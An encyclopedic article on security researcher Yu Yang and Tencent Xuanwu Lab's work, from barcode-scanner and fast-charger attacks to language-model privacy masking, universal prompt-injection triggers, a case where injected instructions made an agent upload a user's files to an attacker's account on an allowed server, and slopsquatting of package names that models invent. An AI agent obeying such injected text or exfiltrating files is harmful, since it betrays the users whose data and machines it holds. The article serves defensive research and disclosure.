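# Yu Yang (TK) and the research of Tencent Xuanwu Lab, from hardware attacks to AI security

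## Yu Yang, the founding of Xuanwu Lab and its hardware attacks, 2014 to 2020

Yu Yang (于旸) is a Chinese computer security researcher who founded and runs Xuanwu Lab, a research group at the internet company Tencent. He publishes papers as Yang Yu and goes by tombkeeper, or TK, online. The lab looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a product do what its owner did not intend. It first became known abroad for attacks on ordinary hardware, on barcode scanners in 2015 and on phone chargers in 2020. Much of its published work since 2023 concerns large language models and AI agents. Large language models are AI models trained on text that answer prompts and write text or code. AI agents are language models connected to tools so that they can run commands, browse or change files. Both are open to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an outsider has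 placed in its input.

### Yu before Tencent

In *BadTunnel*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Yu (2016) said he had started in the industry in 2002 and introduced himself as the person who had made the most money from Microsoft's bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Neowin's *Microsoft awards another $100,000 bounty for finding a Windows 8.1 exploit* (2014) reported that on 14 February 2014 Katie Moussouris of Microsoft publicly congratulated Yu, who was then at NSFOCUS Security Labs, part of a Chinese security company, on $100,000 in new awards. It was the bounty programme's second award of that size, after one to James Forshaw the previous October. Threatpost put the programme's total payments since June 2013 at a little over $253,000, so roughly two fifths of the money had gone to Yu.

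He won it for bypassing mitigations, the operating system protections that make vulnerabilities hard to exploit even before anyone has found and fixed them. A bypass can be worth more than any single bug because it can make many bugs usable again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Pays Another $100K Bug Bounty*, Microsoft wanted "truly novel" techniques that worked against the newest version of Windows. Yu submitted three variants. A Microsoft spokesperson told Threatpost that the company had learned something new, but that the work built on bypasses it already knew.

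Yu presented the research that March at CanSecWest, another security conference. He described a "god mode" in Internet Explorer that an attacker could switch on by overwriting a single byte, but he blacked out much of the detail under an agreement with Microsoft. According to Unit 42's *How To Defend Against Advanced IE Exploitation*, other researchers tried to work out the missing details, and one of them, Yuki Chen, soon posted code with an answer. The code soon disappeared from where he had posted it, but a copy survived.

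### The lab and its neighbours

Tencent set up Xuanwu Lab in the twenty months after that award. Yu was still at NSFOCUS in February 2014, and on 25 October 2015 the lab was already disclosing research at GeekPwn, a hacking event in Shanghai. The lab may have started earlier in that period, because it gave the number XLAB-15-025 to an advisory of 29 December 2015 about Microsoft's browsers. If it numbered its advisories in order, it had produced about two dozen others that year. In 2015 the lab also began Atuin, a software-mapping system whose name it later gave to an AI vulnerability finder.

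Tencent's reasons for founding the lab are less clear than the date. RUSI, a British defence think tank, comes closest to an explanation in a 2025 commentary. It describes how members of an early generation of Chinese hackers, whom it calls the Red 40, founded security companies such as NSFOCUS and later took senior security posts at Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. RUSI counts the heads of Xuanwu Lab and Keen Lab in that generation, which would include Yu. On this account, Tencent, like its rivals, was hiring people known for finding flaws, but Tencent did not itself give this as its motive in the commentary.

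Outsiders easily confuse Tencent's security labs. Tencent Keen Security Lab was formed in January 2016, when an existing group, Keen Team, joined the company. It became known through Pwn2Own, a contest in which teams break into fully updated software in front of judges, and works on operating systems, applications, cloud computing and connected devices. Tencent Zhuque Lab was founded in 2019 under the company's Security Platform Department. It specialises in AI security and makes AI-Infra-Guard, a tool for testing AI systems. Readers sometimes wrongly credit the tool to Xuanwu.

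In July 2020, Xuanwu claimed that few research teams concentrated on design flaws as it did. The claim appeared in a question-and-answer text, carried in translation by CnTechPost's *Tencent reveals major quick-charge vulnerability affecting hundreds of millions of devices* (2020). A bug is a programming mistake, whereas a product with a design flaw works as its programmers intended, and the problem lies in what they intended. The description fits the lab's famous work well but is less true of its daily work. Its list of publications is full of the ordinary bugs that most vulnerability labs look for, in Internet Explorer, Adobe's PDF reader, macOS and Chrome on the iPhone.

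### BadBarcode

Almost every barcode scanner can send what it reads to a computer by acting as a keyboard. It decodes the barcode and sends the characters as keystrokes, as if a clerk had typed them. This is harmless so long as barcodes contain only letters and digits, but Code 128, PDF417 and QR codes can also encode control characters. A person would type these by holding down Ctrl and pressing another key, and many programs treat such combinations as commands.

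Together, these two features let a printed barcode send keystrokes to a computer. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *BadBarcode Vulnerability* explains that a crafted barcode, or a series of them, can open the system's standard dialog boxes, from which an attacker may be able to run commands. The lab called BadBarcode a design flaw and not a bug because neither feature is a mistake on its own. Many manufacturers had also added functions that let a barcode send system-wide hotkeys, including the one that opens the Windows box for launching programs. A scanner in another mode was not necessarily safe either, because scanning a setup barcode could switch it into keyboard mode.

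The attack also works without a printed barcode. A laser scanner reads the pattern of light that comes back to it, and a laser flashing fast enough can imitate that pattern. The lab demonstrated this on video and gave a theoretical range of 1,000 metres.

Xuanwu Lab disclosed BadBarcode at GeekPwn in October 2015 and again on 12 November at PacSec, a conference in Tokyo. The demonstration that made headlines used a fake boarding pass. When someone passed it under a scanner, a command window opened on the computer next to the scanner. The boarding pass was a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. Yu told Motherboard (2015) that airports widely used that model of scanner.

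Yu was the public face of the work, but probably not its main author. The lab credits him and his colleague Hyperchem Ma jointly, while Help Net Security's *BadBarcode* (2015) reports that Ma did most of the work and gave the talk at PacSec.

The lab confirmed the flaw in 16 scanner models, each from a different manufacturer, including Motorola/Zebra, Honeywell, Datalogic, Denso, Cognex and the Chinese firm Newland. It argued that the vast majority of the world's scanners must also be vulnerable, since any model that acts as a keyboard and reads one of the three formats meets the conditions. That seems sound for the scanners, but an attacker could not necessarily take over every computer attached to one. The lab wrote that the computer must also have hotkeys that perform privileged operations, which depends on how each shop or airport has set up its machines. An attacker could still profit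 without taking over the computer, for example by sending keystrokes that change the discount at a till.

It was unclear who should fix the flaw. The researchers told Help Net Security that it was hard even to decide whether the fault lay with the scanners or with the computers behind them. The lab asked for a CVE number, which would have listed the flaw in the public catalogue that administrators and security tools use to track vulnerabilities. MITRE, the American organisation that runs the catalogue, refused because the affected product was not "in scope for CVE at this time". The lab also approached some of the vendors and found them "lacking enough incentive" to act. It suspected that they were reluctant because the problem was so widespread. This is plausible, since a manufacturer loses no customers by leaving in a flaw that all its competitors share.

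They recommended that manufacturers ship scanners with support for barcodes that send Ctrl combinations and the manufacturers' special functions both turned off, since most users never need either. Only the host computer should be able to turn them on, because if a barcode could do it, an attacker would print that barcode first. Anyone still using a vulnerable scanner could disable the dangerous hotkeys on the computer.

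Yu told Motherboard that he did not know what criminals might do with BadBarcode, but that it was "really a serious problem", and more than a way to drink beer without paying, because scanners were everywhere. The security company Sophos looked at the same research that November and was less impressed. It remarked on the difference a cool name makes and suggested that a plainer title would have mentioned "sloppily coded apps". Sophos saw BadBarcode as a familiar failure to validate input. A programmer expects Code 39, an older format that holds little beyond capital letters and digits, and writes a program that accepts whatever the scanner sends. If an attacker presents a Code 128 barcode instead, the scanner decodes it and the program receives characters that the programmer thought impossible. The fix is for the program to check input before using it.

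But Sophos then conceded much of the lab's case. The operating system acts on some key combinations before the application receives anything, so even an application that checks its input perfectly can be too late. To be safe, the programmer has to hook into Windows at a low level and inspect each keystroke first. Few till programmers would think of that, and the lab's point is that the scanner's keyboard mode makes it necessary. Sophos was right, though, that a careful software maker could protect its customers without waiting for the scanner industry. Sophos also wrote that Ma had studied only one-dimensional (striped) barcodes, but the lab's own page covers QR codes too, with a demonstration.

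In 2015 the lab expected the flaw to persist "for a very long time". Five years later it told CnTechPost that it had kept working with Chinese scanner makers throughout, and that their newly produced devices were safe. This assurance did not cover foreign manufacturers or scanners already in use.

### BadTunnel, and how Yu picked his targets

Yu took the same approach to network protocols. BadTunnel, which Yu presented at Black Hat in August 2016, exploited the way Windows uses NetBIOS to look up the names of nearby computers. NetBIOS is so old that its designers assumed only machines on the local network would use it. But Windows could also send a NetBIOS query to an internet address, for instance when a web page or document pointed it to a shared folder there. Firewalls that let the query out would let traffic back in by the same route, and the query revealed the number an outsider needed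 to forge a believable answer and redirect the victim's traffic. Yu wrote that the attack worked on every version of Windows back to Windows 95.

Microsoft fixed BadTunnel in June 2016, making it an N-day vulnerability, one that is publicly known but still endangers systems that haven't been updated. Windows XP machines would remain unpatched because Microsoft had stopped supporting them, so Yu advised their owners to consider turning off the old protocol.

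His last slide is the closest he came in these years to a rule for choosing targets. It adapts the opening of *Star Trek* into a mission "To explore strange attack surfaces", to seek out new flaws, and to go where no hacker has gone. An attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can feed something into a system. The slide was a joke, so it is weak evidence of a research philosophy, but it fits the lab's record of unusual attacks, such as entering keystrokes through a barcode and using a charger to cause damage.

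### BadPower

Tencent Xuanwu Lab published its notice on BadPower, a flaw in fast chargers, on 16 July 2020. Older USB chargers supplied little power and took hours to fill a phone, but by 2020 fast chargers could supply 20 volts and 100 watts, enough for a laptop. A fast charger cannot safely send full power to every device, so it first negotiates with the device it is connected to. If the device does not support fast charging, the charger stays at 5 volts. The charger's firmware, the program in its chip, controls this process, so anyone who can rewrite the firmware can make the charger ignore the limit. Paganini (2020) reports in *BadPower attack could burn your device through fast charging* that the charger can then send 20 volts to a device that can take only 5.

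Attackers could rewrite the firmware because negotiating requires the cable to carry data as well as power. A Taiwanese article on the notice, *騰訊安全玄武實驗室發現安全問題「BadPower」,透過快充對設備進行物理攻擊*, describes two causes. Some manufacturers had provided a way to read and write the firmware through the data channel, and either did not check who was using it or checked badly. Others had made programming errors in the charging protocol that corrupted the chip's memory, which also let attackers rewrite the firmware.

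An attacker could reach a charger in two ways. The attacker can plug in a special device that passes for a phone. Alternatively, malicious software on the victim's own phone or laptop can rewrite the charger's firmware the next time the owner plugs in, and the charger then damages whatever it powers. The second way is more worrying because the attacker can infect the phone over a network and never has to come near the charger.

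The lab counted 234 fast-charging products on the market and tested 35 of them. At least 18 had the flaw, across eight brands and nine models of charging chip. An attacker could use an ordinary phone or laptop to attack 11 of the 18. The lab also looked at 34 makers of charging chips and found at least 18 whose chips accept new firmware after the product has left the factory.

Tencent estimated from these results that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices, and suggested that no earlier digital attack on the physical world had reached so far. The estimate depends on how representative the sample was. The lab tested 35 products, about 15 percent of the models, and unless it chose them at random, the failure rate of one half may not hold for the other models, let alone for the number of units sold. Still, the flawed products came from eight brands, too many for one careless manufacturer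 to explain, and the problem would be substantial even if the true rate were a good deal lower.

The evidence of damage is thinner than some headlines implied. Halfacree wrote in *"BadPower" Attack Leverages High-Speed USB Charging to Damage Devices, Start Fires* that the attack had proved able to do damage "through to the point of fire". The lab more cautiously wrote that the overload would permanently burn out chips in the receiving device in most cases, would not harm a few devices with better protection, and might endanger the surroundings in rare cases. It had burned out one smartphone in its first test and then stopped testing phones because of the cost. The lab did have a reason to worry about more serious damage. In one attacked device, the ruined chip sat between the two terminals of the lithium battery, and its resistance had dropped from infinite to tens of ohms, so current could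 now flow between the terminals.

For chargers already sold, the lab's main remedy was new firmware. Manufacturers could install it at service centres, though it is unclear how many owners would take a charger in, or send an update to phones that would then update the charger. Because the attack also works by rewriting the firmware, manufacturers can usually repair a vulnerable charger this way. For new products, the lab told manufacturers to check the firmware's code for common vulnerabilities, and either to verify any firmware that arrives over USB or to remove the ability to update that way. It also wanted the national standard for fast charging to include safety requirements. It advised owners to avoid lending out their chargers and not to use fast chargers with devices that lack fast charging, which tend to have weaker protection against overload.

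The lab had reported BadPower to CNVD, China's national vulnerability database, on 27 March, almost four months before it went public. Xiaomi and Anker, two of the larger charger makers, had contributed to the research, and the lab was to test future products for safety. The scanner makers had been much less receptive to BadBarcode.

In its answers that July, which name no individual author, the lab attributed such differences to timing. In late 2017 it had found a flaw in the fingerprint readers that phone makers were starting to put under their screens. The technology was so new that the industry could correct the flaw at the source. The BadBarcode flaw had been in scanners for a decade or two before anyone pointed it out. Fast charging was only a few years old, but its makers had left security out of the design, and the lab added that the makers did not yet fully understand the risks from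 their suppliers. A brand that buys a charging chip also gets the chip's weaknesses. Programmers face the same problem with the software supply chain, the outside packages and components they use to build a program.

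## First work on language models: private prompts, security alerts and prompt injection, 2023 to 2025

Anyone who uses ChatGPT or a similar service sends everything they type to the company that runs it. Xuanwu Lab's first paper on language models, posted in September 2023, describes a method meant to keep the private parts of that text on the user's own device. *Hide and Seek (HaS)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses two small models on a phone or computer. The first hides names, dates and places in the prompt. The cloud model works on the masked text, and the second small model restores the real details in the answer. Yu is the last of the paper's four authors and its corresponding author, who handles questions about it. His colleague Yu Chen is the first author.

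Cryptography offers stronger protection. With multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, a server can work on data that it cannot read. But both are slow, and the company running the model would have to modify it to support them. Masking takes little computation and requires no changes to the model, because only the prompt changes. Earlier masking tools could not restore the hidden details in the answer, and Chen and colleagues wanted to solve that problem.

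### Hiding and restoring

The paper shows how the method processes a short news item. In the item, the FBI is investigating a cyber attack on a large company, which took place at the company's headquarters in Washington DC on August 10, 2023, and suspects a foreign government. The item gives the FBI's full name in brackets after the abbreviation.

HaS can mask this in two ways. The generative variant replaces details with made-up ones. The FBI becomes the CIA, with the name in brackets changed to match, the date becomes September 15, 2025, and Washington becomes New York City. The label-based variant replaces each detail with a category label, using ORG for the organisation, DATE for the date, and separate GPE (geopolitical entity) labels for Washington and D.C.

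The version with substitutes still looks like an ordinary news item, so the cloud model can treat it as one. But the CIA and the FBI are similar enough that an eavesdropper who suspects a substitution has an obvious first guess. Chen and colleagues planned further training to make such near-synonyms rarer. A label reveals only the category of what it replaces, but it also gives the cloud model less information.

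A simple search and replace can't always restore the details. If the user wants a translation into Chinese, for example, the answer will contain the Chinese name of the CIA, so a program that searches for the English letters to replace them with "FBI" will find nothing. HaS instead gives the second local model the original text, the masked text and the cloud model's translation of the masked text, and the local model uses them to translate the original. A small model can presumably manage this because it has a nearly identical example to follow.

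Chen and colleagues wrote that HaS does not work where the answer depends on the exact meaning of the hidden words, as in looking up facts or continuing a text. If someone asks who ran the FBI in 2023 and the cloud model receives a question about the CIA, it will name the wrong person, and restoring the original words will not correct the name. HaS suits translation, summaries and polishing, where the answer is a reworked form of the user's own text.

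It also hides less than a user might expect, leaving verbs, other ordinary words and sentence structure visible. In the FBI example, the provider still learns that an organisation is investigating a cyber attack on a big company and suspects a foreign government. That could be enough to identify a well-reported incident. The paper's 14 categories of private detail include people, sums of money, buildings and languages, but not passwords or phone numbers.

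### The tests

Chen and colleagues took 19,703 samples from a collection of news articles and used OpenAI's models to produce masked and restored versions of them. They trained their small models on 80 percent of this material and kept the rest for testing. The small models were versions of BLOOMZ, an open language model, with 560 million or 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The label-based variant needed no training for the hiding step because spaCy, a text-analysis tool, could already find and classify names.

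The team then simulated an attacker who has intercepted the masked text, which the language model's provider can do without any effort, and trains their own model to guess the original. The team trained this model on another 30,000 news samples. They scored protection as one minus the similarity between the original text and the attacker's reconstruction, so a perfect reconstruction would score 0.

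They tested how much the masking reduced usefulness on two tasks. The first was sorting BBC news articles by topic, scored with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missed answers. The second was translation, scored with METEOR, which measures how closely a text matches a reference translation.

| Masking | Protection | Topic sorting (F1) | Translation (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
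| None | – | 91.20 | 61.95 |
| Substitutes, smaller model | 0.312 | 91.36 | 58.45 |
| Substitutes, larger model | 0.326 | 90.98 | 60.52 |
| Labels | 0.407 | 90.14 | 58.94 with the smaller restoring model, 61.43 with the larger |

Labels protected the text better. Stealing the lab's models and using them as a starting point made little difference to the attacker, as no score changed by more than 0.015.

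The protection score is hard to interpret, however, because it compares whole texts, and HaS leaves most of the words in a news article unchanged. An attacker who recovered very few of the secrets could still produce a text that closely resembled the original, so a score of 0.33 does not mean that two thirds of the secrets were recovered. Chen and colleagues gave no score for masked text before any attack, which would have shown how much of the similarity was already there. The scores are still useful for comparing labels with substitutes, but they do not measure how likely someone is to uncover a particular name.

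In topic sorting, substitutes preserved more of the meaning than labels did. Labels lowered the F1 score by about one point, while substitutes barely changed it. The smaller model scored slightly higher with substitutes than with the unmasked text, but that is probably noise. This was an easy test for a masking method, because an article about a football match is still recognisable as sport without the names of the players and clubs.

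The results for translation were different. With the larger restoring model, labels lowered the METEOR score by less than 1 percent and substitutes lowered it by 2.3 percent. Chen and colleagues concluded that the restoring model works better with labels, even though labels remove more information. That conclusion depends somewhat on the measure, because labels also led on BLEU, another translation score, but substitutes were slightly ahead on all three versions of a third, ROUGE. The reference translations came from the translation service DeepL, so all of these scores measure agreement with DeepL rather than accuracy. The results do support the conclusion that, with the larger model, either kind of masking does little harm to translation.

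### HaS in 2026

The lab has since moved towards labels. In February 2026 Tianchu Chen, another of its researchers, described HaS as a masking technology that uses "semantic isomorphic" tags, in a post that mainly introduced the lab's plugin for coding agents. He proposed using it to protect secrets in code, which the 2023 categories did not cover. Programmers often leave cloud access keys, database logins and passwords for internal systems in their code, and a coding agent uploads large pieces of that code to a cloud model as it works. HaS would replace each secret with a placeholder before the upload and restore it in the model's response. Chen described this as something the lab was exploring.

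HaS looks better suited to secrets in code than to news. A cloud model writes better about the FBI if it knows that the subject is the FBI, but it can write code that uses a password without having the password. But the restoring step has to be exact for code, because a key with one wrong character does not work, while a translation with a slightly wrong name is still readable.

A newer HaS model for text has 600 million parameters, about as many as the smaller 2023 model. The hosting company Featherless AI lists the lab as the model's publisher on its page *HaS Text Model*. According to the model's description, *HaS Text Model (Full Precision)*, it handles eight languages and covers about 70,000 types of private detail, and users can add their own.

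Its tags also carry more information than the old labels. In 2023 every organisation in a text became the same ORG, so a cloud model could not distinguish the buyer from the seller in a contract. The new tags number each organisation and add a category and an attribute, so the cloud model can distinguish a contract sum from other amounts, or a city from a street address. If a company appears under its full name, a short name and a Chinese name, all three get the same number, and the numbering can carry over from one message to the next. The model can also leave public names unchanged. In one example it keeps the name of a large Chinese bank but hides a private person's name and phone number. This may make it usable for some of the factual questions on which the 2023 version failed.

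The local model keeps a list that matches each tag with the real detail and uses it to restore the answer. The description gives detailed speed figures, such as reading about 4,900 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on a recent Apple laptop chip. It gives no figures for how often the model overlooks a private detail or restores one wrongly, which would be more important for a privacy tool.

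Yu Chen's online handle, alohachen, also appears as the author of a HaS add-on for the AI agent OpenClaw. ClawKit's March 2026 directory entry, *has-privacy*, lists 21 kinds of detail the add-on can blur or cover in images, including faces, fingerprints and number plates.

Even with better tags, masking fails whenever the local model does not recognise something as private. In *面向在线生成式人工智能服务的隐私保护方法*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this objection to prompt masking in general. They added that a good recogniser usually needs a lot of labelled data, which is expensive to get and can itself leak. They propose training the recogniser on sensitive data from many people's devices under strict privacy protection.

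The list that matches tags to real details is another weak point, because anyone who obtains it can undo the masking. An audit of ClawHub's *Has Anonymizer*, a similar add-on whose connection with the lab is unclear, warned that the tool saved such a list to disk along with the original text. A tool like that hides the details from the cloud provider but leaves them readable to anyone who breaks into the user's computer.

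Other companies have built small models for the hiding step. NVIDIA's *Privasis Cleaner 4B*, with 4 billion parameters, removes the kinds of detail the user specifies in an instruction. NVIDIA intends it for jobs such as preparing sensitive text for research, where nobody needs to restore the details.

### Sorting security alerts

In January 2024 Tencent Xuanwu Lab described a system in which a language model does part of a security analyst's job. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors their computers and raises an alert when something matches a rule. The rules don't incorporate wider knowledge of security, so they raise many false alarms, and the customer often lacks the expertise to tell which alerts matter. Experts can tell, but they are expensive and cannot keep up when the number of alerts jumps.

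The lab's system, by Guannan Wang and Guancheng Li, uses a language model with security knowledge to judge each alert, and investigates and collects evidence automatically. The lab wrote that the system could process very large numbers of alerts and would lower costs.

Alerts contain sensitive information about a company's computers, and the lab noted that some companies did not want to upload them to a cloud service. The same concern had led to HaS, but here the lab let customers run the whole system on their own machines. Customers who can afford to run a capable enough model this way don't need masking. In March 2025 the lab described how it had installed the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek on a machine without graphics processors. The setup cost about 38,000 yuan and reached a peak of 7.17 tokens per second. The lab did this to keep data private and to make it easier to study the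 security of large models and train smaller ones from them.

Sorting alerts has since become a commercial use of language models. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, from the American security company CrowdStrike, describes models that label each alert a real threat or a false alarm and attach a confidence score. CrowdStrike has also been studying whether step-by-step reasoning makes the labels more accurate and easier to check.

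### Prompt injection

An alert can include file names and commands that an attacker chose, so a model that sorts alerts may be reading text from the attacker it is meant to detect. Many other uses of language models have the same problem, and the lab's next paper was about how much an attacker could do with such text.

*Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (Liang, Li and Yu, 2024) showed that one piece of injected text, called a trigger, can make a model produce almost exactly the output an attacker wants. Earlier prompt injections often took a skilled attacker several attempts and depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. A trigger works for different outputs and in many prompts, so an attacker can reuse it. The danger is greatest with agents, because an agent may run what its model writes. A coding assistant, for example, could run an attacker's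 commands and hand over control of the user's computer. The lab presented the work at Black Hat USA in August 2025.

One way to defend an agent in 2026 is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork, for example, can by default send data only to approved internet addresses, so an attacker who hijacks it cannot easily get the user's files out. In January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor found a way around this, as Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic's own servers were on the approved list, so injected instructions could make the agent upload the files to the attacker's account there. As with BadBarcode, the attack combined features that each worked as intended. This single case does not show how well other products resist such attacks, but it does show that a list of trusted addresses is not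 enough if an attacker can open an account at one of them.

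## Flaws in the software around AI agents, 2025 and 2026

An attacker can sometimes take over an AI service without prompt injection, by exploiting ordinary flaws in the programs it runs on. In early 2026 the lab published an advisory about one such program, a white paper about another, and a study of the third-party software that coding agents bring in themselves.

### ComfyUI-Manager

ComfyUI is a program for generating images with AI models such as Stable Diffusion. Users build a workflow by connecting boxes on screen, and an add-on called ComfyUI-Manager installs extra boxes, models and other components. In January 2026 the lab disclosed a flaw in the add-on, CVE-2025-67303, found by its researcher Ricter Zheng. According to Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Arbitrary File Upload Leading to RCE in ComfyUI-Manager* (2026), a remote attacker could run code on the server without logging in and so take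 it over completely.

The add-on kept its settings in a folder that ComfyUI's web interface exposed. Anyone who could reach the interface over a network could change them, including the security level and the list of sources for new components. Version 3.38 of the add-on moves the settings to a folder that the web interface blocks, and raises any security level below "normal" to normal. ComfyUI only blocks that folder from version 0.3.76, so users have to update both programs. If ComfyUI is older, the new add-on switches to its strictest security level and refuses new installations. The lab told users they would also have to migrate data by hand.

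The lab wrote that the flaw affected "out-of-the-box configurations". But in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2422* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the maintainers list ComfyUI's default installation as unaffected because it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The two accounts are consistent if the lab meant that opening the server to the network was enough to expose it, without any other mistake by the owner.

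### Browsers in the data centre

Many chatbots that answer questions from the web open pages in a browser in the provider's data centre. In February 2026, Li and Wang argued in *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* that such a browser is a much greater risk than one on a user's computer. Both run code from every page they open, and Chrome's developers fixed more than 1,600 vulnerabilities in the browser between 2020 and 2025. An attacker who takes over the browser on a laptop reaches one person's data, but a browser in a data centre may serve many users and several products at once, and may share a network with databases and internal services. Its output also goes to a model, which a page can mislead with false content or a prompt injection.

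The usual protections are quick updates and a sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked browser away from the rest of the machine. Li and Wang found that companies often went without one or both. Some teams stayed on an old version because they worried that a new one would display pages differently. Others turned the sandbox off because, with it on, Chrome needed extra permissions to start inside a container, the isolated package in which a server runs a program. Even with both protections, a company remains open to zero-days, flaws that the maker has not yet fixed, and Li and Wang expected attackers to use them on such valuable targets.

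The researchers tested several AI products and found ways to run code on the servers behind more than one of them. The affected products had over a billion users combined. All four cases in the white paper involved outdated browsers, so they are better evidence that companies neglect updates than that updates are not enough. The argument about zero-days is based on what attackers stand to gain. One case does support adding more barriers, because the researchers could reach an internal service of the cloud platform even with the sandbox on.

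Li and Wang proposed several layers of defence, starting with switching off the parts of the browser that a company's task doesn't need. Graphics acceleration accounted for about 16 percent of Chrome's high-severity vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, and the compiler that speeds up JavaScript for another 23 percent. They estimated that disabling both would avoid nearly 40 percent of such vulnerabilities, though pages run more slowly without the compiler. They also advised companies to keep the browser off their internal networks, let it write only to temporary folders, and ideally start a fresh browser for each task and destroy it afterwards.

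The innermost layer is SEChrome, a tool that the lab released as open source. A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. SEChrome checks these calls and blocks any that its rules do not allow. For files and programs, the rules list what the browser may use and forbid everything else. An attacker who has taken over the browser therefore still can't read the server's passwords or start their own programs.

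SEChrome can check requests with either seccomp or ptrace. Seccomp, a filter inside the Linux kernel, slowed Chrome by less than 2 percent on each of three standard benchmarks, but it needs a privilege that some cloud services do not grant. Ptrace, a tracing mechanism outside the kernel, needs no special privilege and can examine requests in more detail, but it slowed Chrome by 11 to 33 percent.

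Li and Wang reported that SEChrome stopped every attack they tried on older versions of Chrome, and listed five of the vulnerabilities. One of the five could not be exploited because they had turned off the part of the browser that contained it. These were known exploits that nobody had adapted to get around SEChrome, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows it is there. SEChrome also cannot protect the model from what it reads, because a page with a prompt injection in its text makes no suspicious system calls.

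### Ghost Dependencies

A coding agent can add flawed software to a project even when no attacker is involved. If a user asks for a website, the agent decides which outside packages to use, lists them in a file and downloads them, often without asking anyone. It gets them from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can upload a package. In February 2026 Tianchu Chen called two risks in this process "Ghost Dependencies". "Ghost versions" are outdated releases that a model chooses because they were common in its training data. "Ghost package names" are names the model has made up for packages that don't exist.

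Outdated versions expose a project to N-day vulnerabilities, and an attacker can scan for projects that contain them. An attacker can exploit an invented package name by registering it, uploading malicious code and waiting for an agent to install it. Other researchers call this slopsquatting. It resembles the older trick of registering misspellings of popular names and waiting for a programmer to mistype one. Chen considered the new form worse because models invent names in patterns that an attacker can learn, and because often nobody sees the name before the agent installs the package. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of AI-written software, relates this lack of human review to an agent's level of autonomy. Up to level L2, a developer still has to choose to install the package, but from L3 the agent may install it alone.

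Chen tested one model, which he called Model A without identifying it. He wrote that it came close to the best models on benchmarks and was among the five most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. For Python websites, its package lists almost always included versions from 2023 or earlier. When he asked for something more unusual, such as components to improve a web project's look, it invented package names in up to 40 percent of runs.

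He followed this with two experiments. In the first, an agent using Model A built and deployed a Python website. It chose an old component with a critical SQL injection vulnerability, which could have let an attacker insert commands into the site's database queries and steal data. In the second, the lab registered a package name that Model A often invented, under several version numbers that the model tended to give. The package contained no code. It was downloaded over 500 times in 20 days, nearly a thousandth as many times as the real package. The lab then deleted the versions but kept the name so nobody else could take it.

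Chen tested only one model, so his results may not apply to others. The 40 percent is the highest figure he found, not an average, and he did not report how many runs it was based on.

The downloads are even harder to interpret, because a registry counts them without recording whether an agent, a programmer or an automatic scanner made them. Aikido, a security company, estimates that a new npm package gets 60 to 100 downloads per version from noise alone. At that rate, a package with five to nine versions would reach 500 downloads without any real users. Chen did not give the number of versions or name the registry, but he excluded copies made by mirror servers and found that the package had significantly more downloads than unused packages. Some of the interest was therefore probably real, but the total does not show how much came from agents.

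Some agents do try to install invented packages. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen described registering the npm name react-codeshift in January 2026. A language model had invented the name, and instruction files for agents in 237 GitHub projects already referred to it. People had copied and even translated the files without checking that the package existed. Downloads of the empty package soon began. Once a name like this is in an instruction file, any agent that reads the file will find it, even if no model makes the same mistake again.

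### How often models invent names

The largest recent measurement found much lower rates than Chen's. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The questions came from a study of 2024 models by Spracklen and colleagues, who found average rates of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones.

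Chen's figure of 40 percent appears to count runs in which the model invented a name. The closest comparison is the share of Churilov's answers that contained an invented name, which was 2.2 to 3.4 percent, less than a tenth of Chen's figure. The choice of prompts could explain much of the gap. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 Python requests to a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and checked the package names automatically. After a second try, 0 to 10 percent of routine requests still produced a suspect name, compared with 40 to 73 percent of requests written to induce one. A rate of 40 percent is therefore believable for awkward requests but a poor estimate for everyday use.

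Chen also described the invented names as predictable and specific to each model, but Churilov found some overlap. On average, about a fifth of the names invented by any two models were common to both, and all five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of those 104 could reach the customers of several AI companies at once, though the registries' rules protect some of the names.

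Attackers have made little use of this so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the code of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov did not test agents, which can look up a package before using it. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can choose another. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, so the agent gets no error that would reveal its mistake.

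### Outdated versions in real agents

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether coding agents choose outdated package versions. They gave two agents 60 tasks that never mentioned a package, and ran each task three times. They called a version stale if the agent's choice ruled out the latest release. Among runs in which the agent used the expected package, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 29 percent, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39 percent. The rates depended heavily on the kind of project.

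| Kind of project | Stale runs, Claude Code | Stale runs, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated build jobs) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

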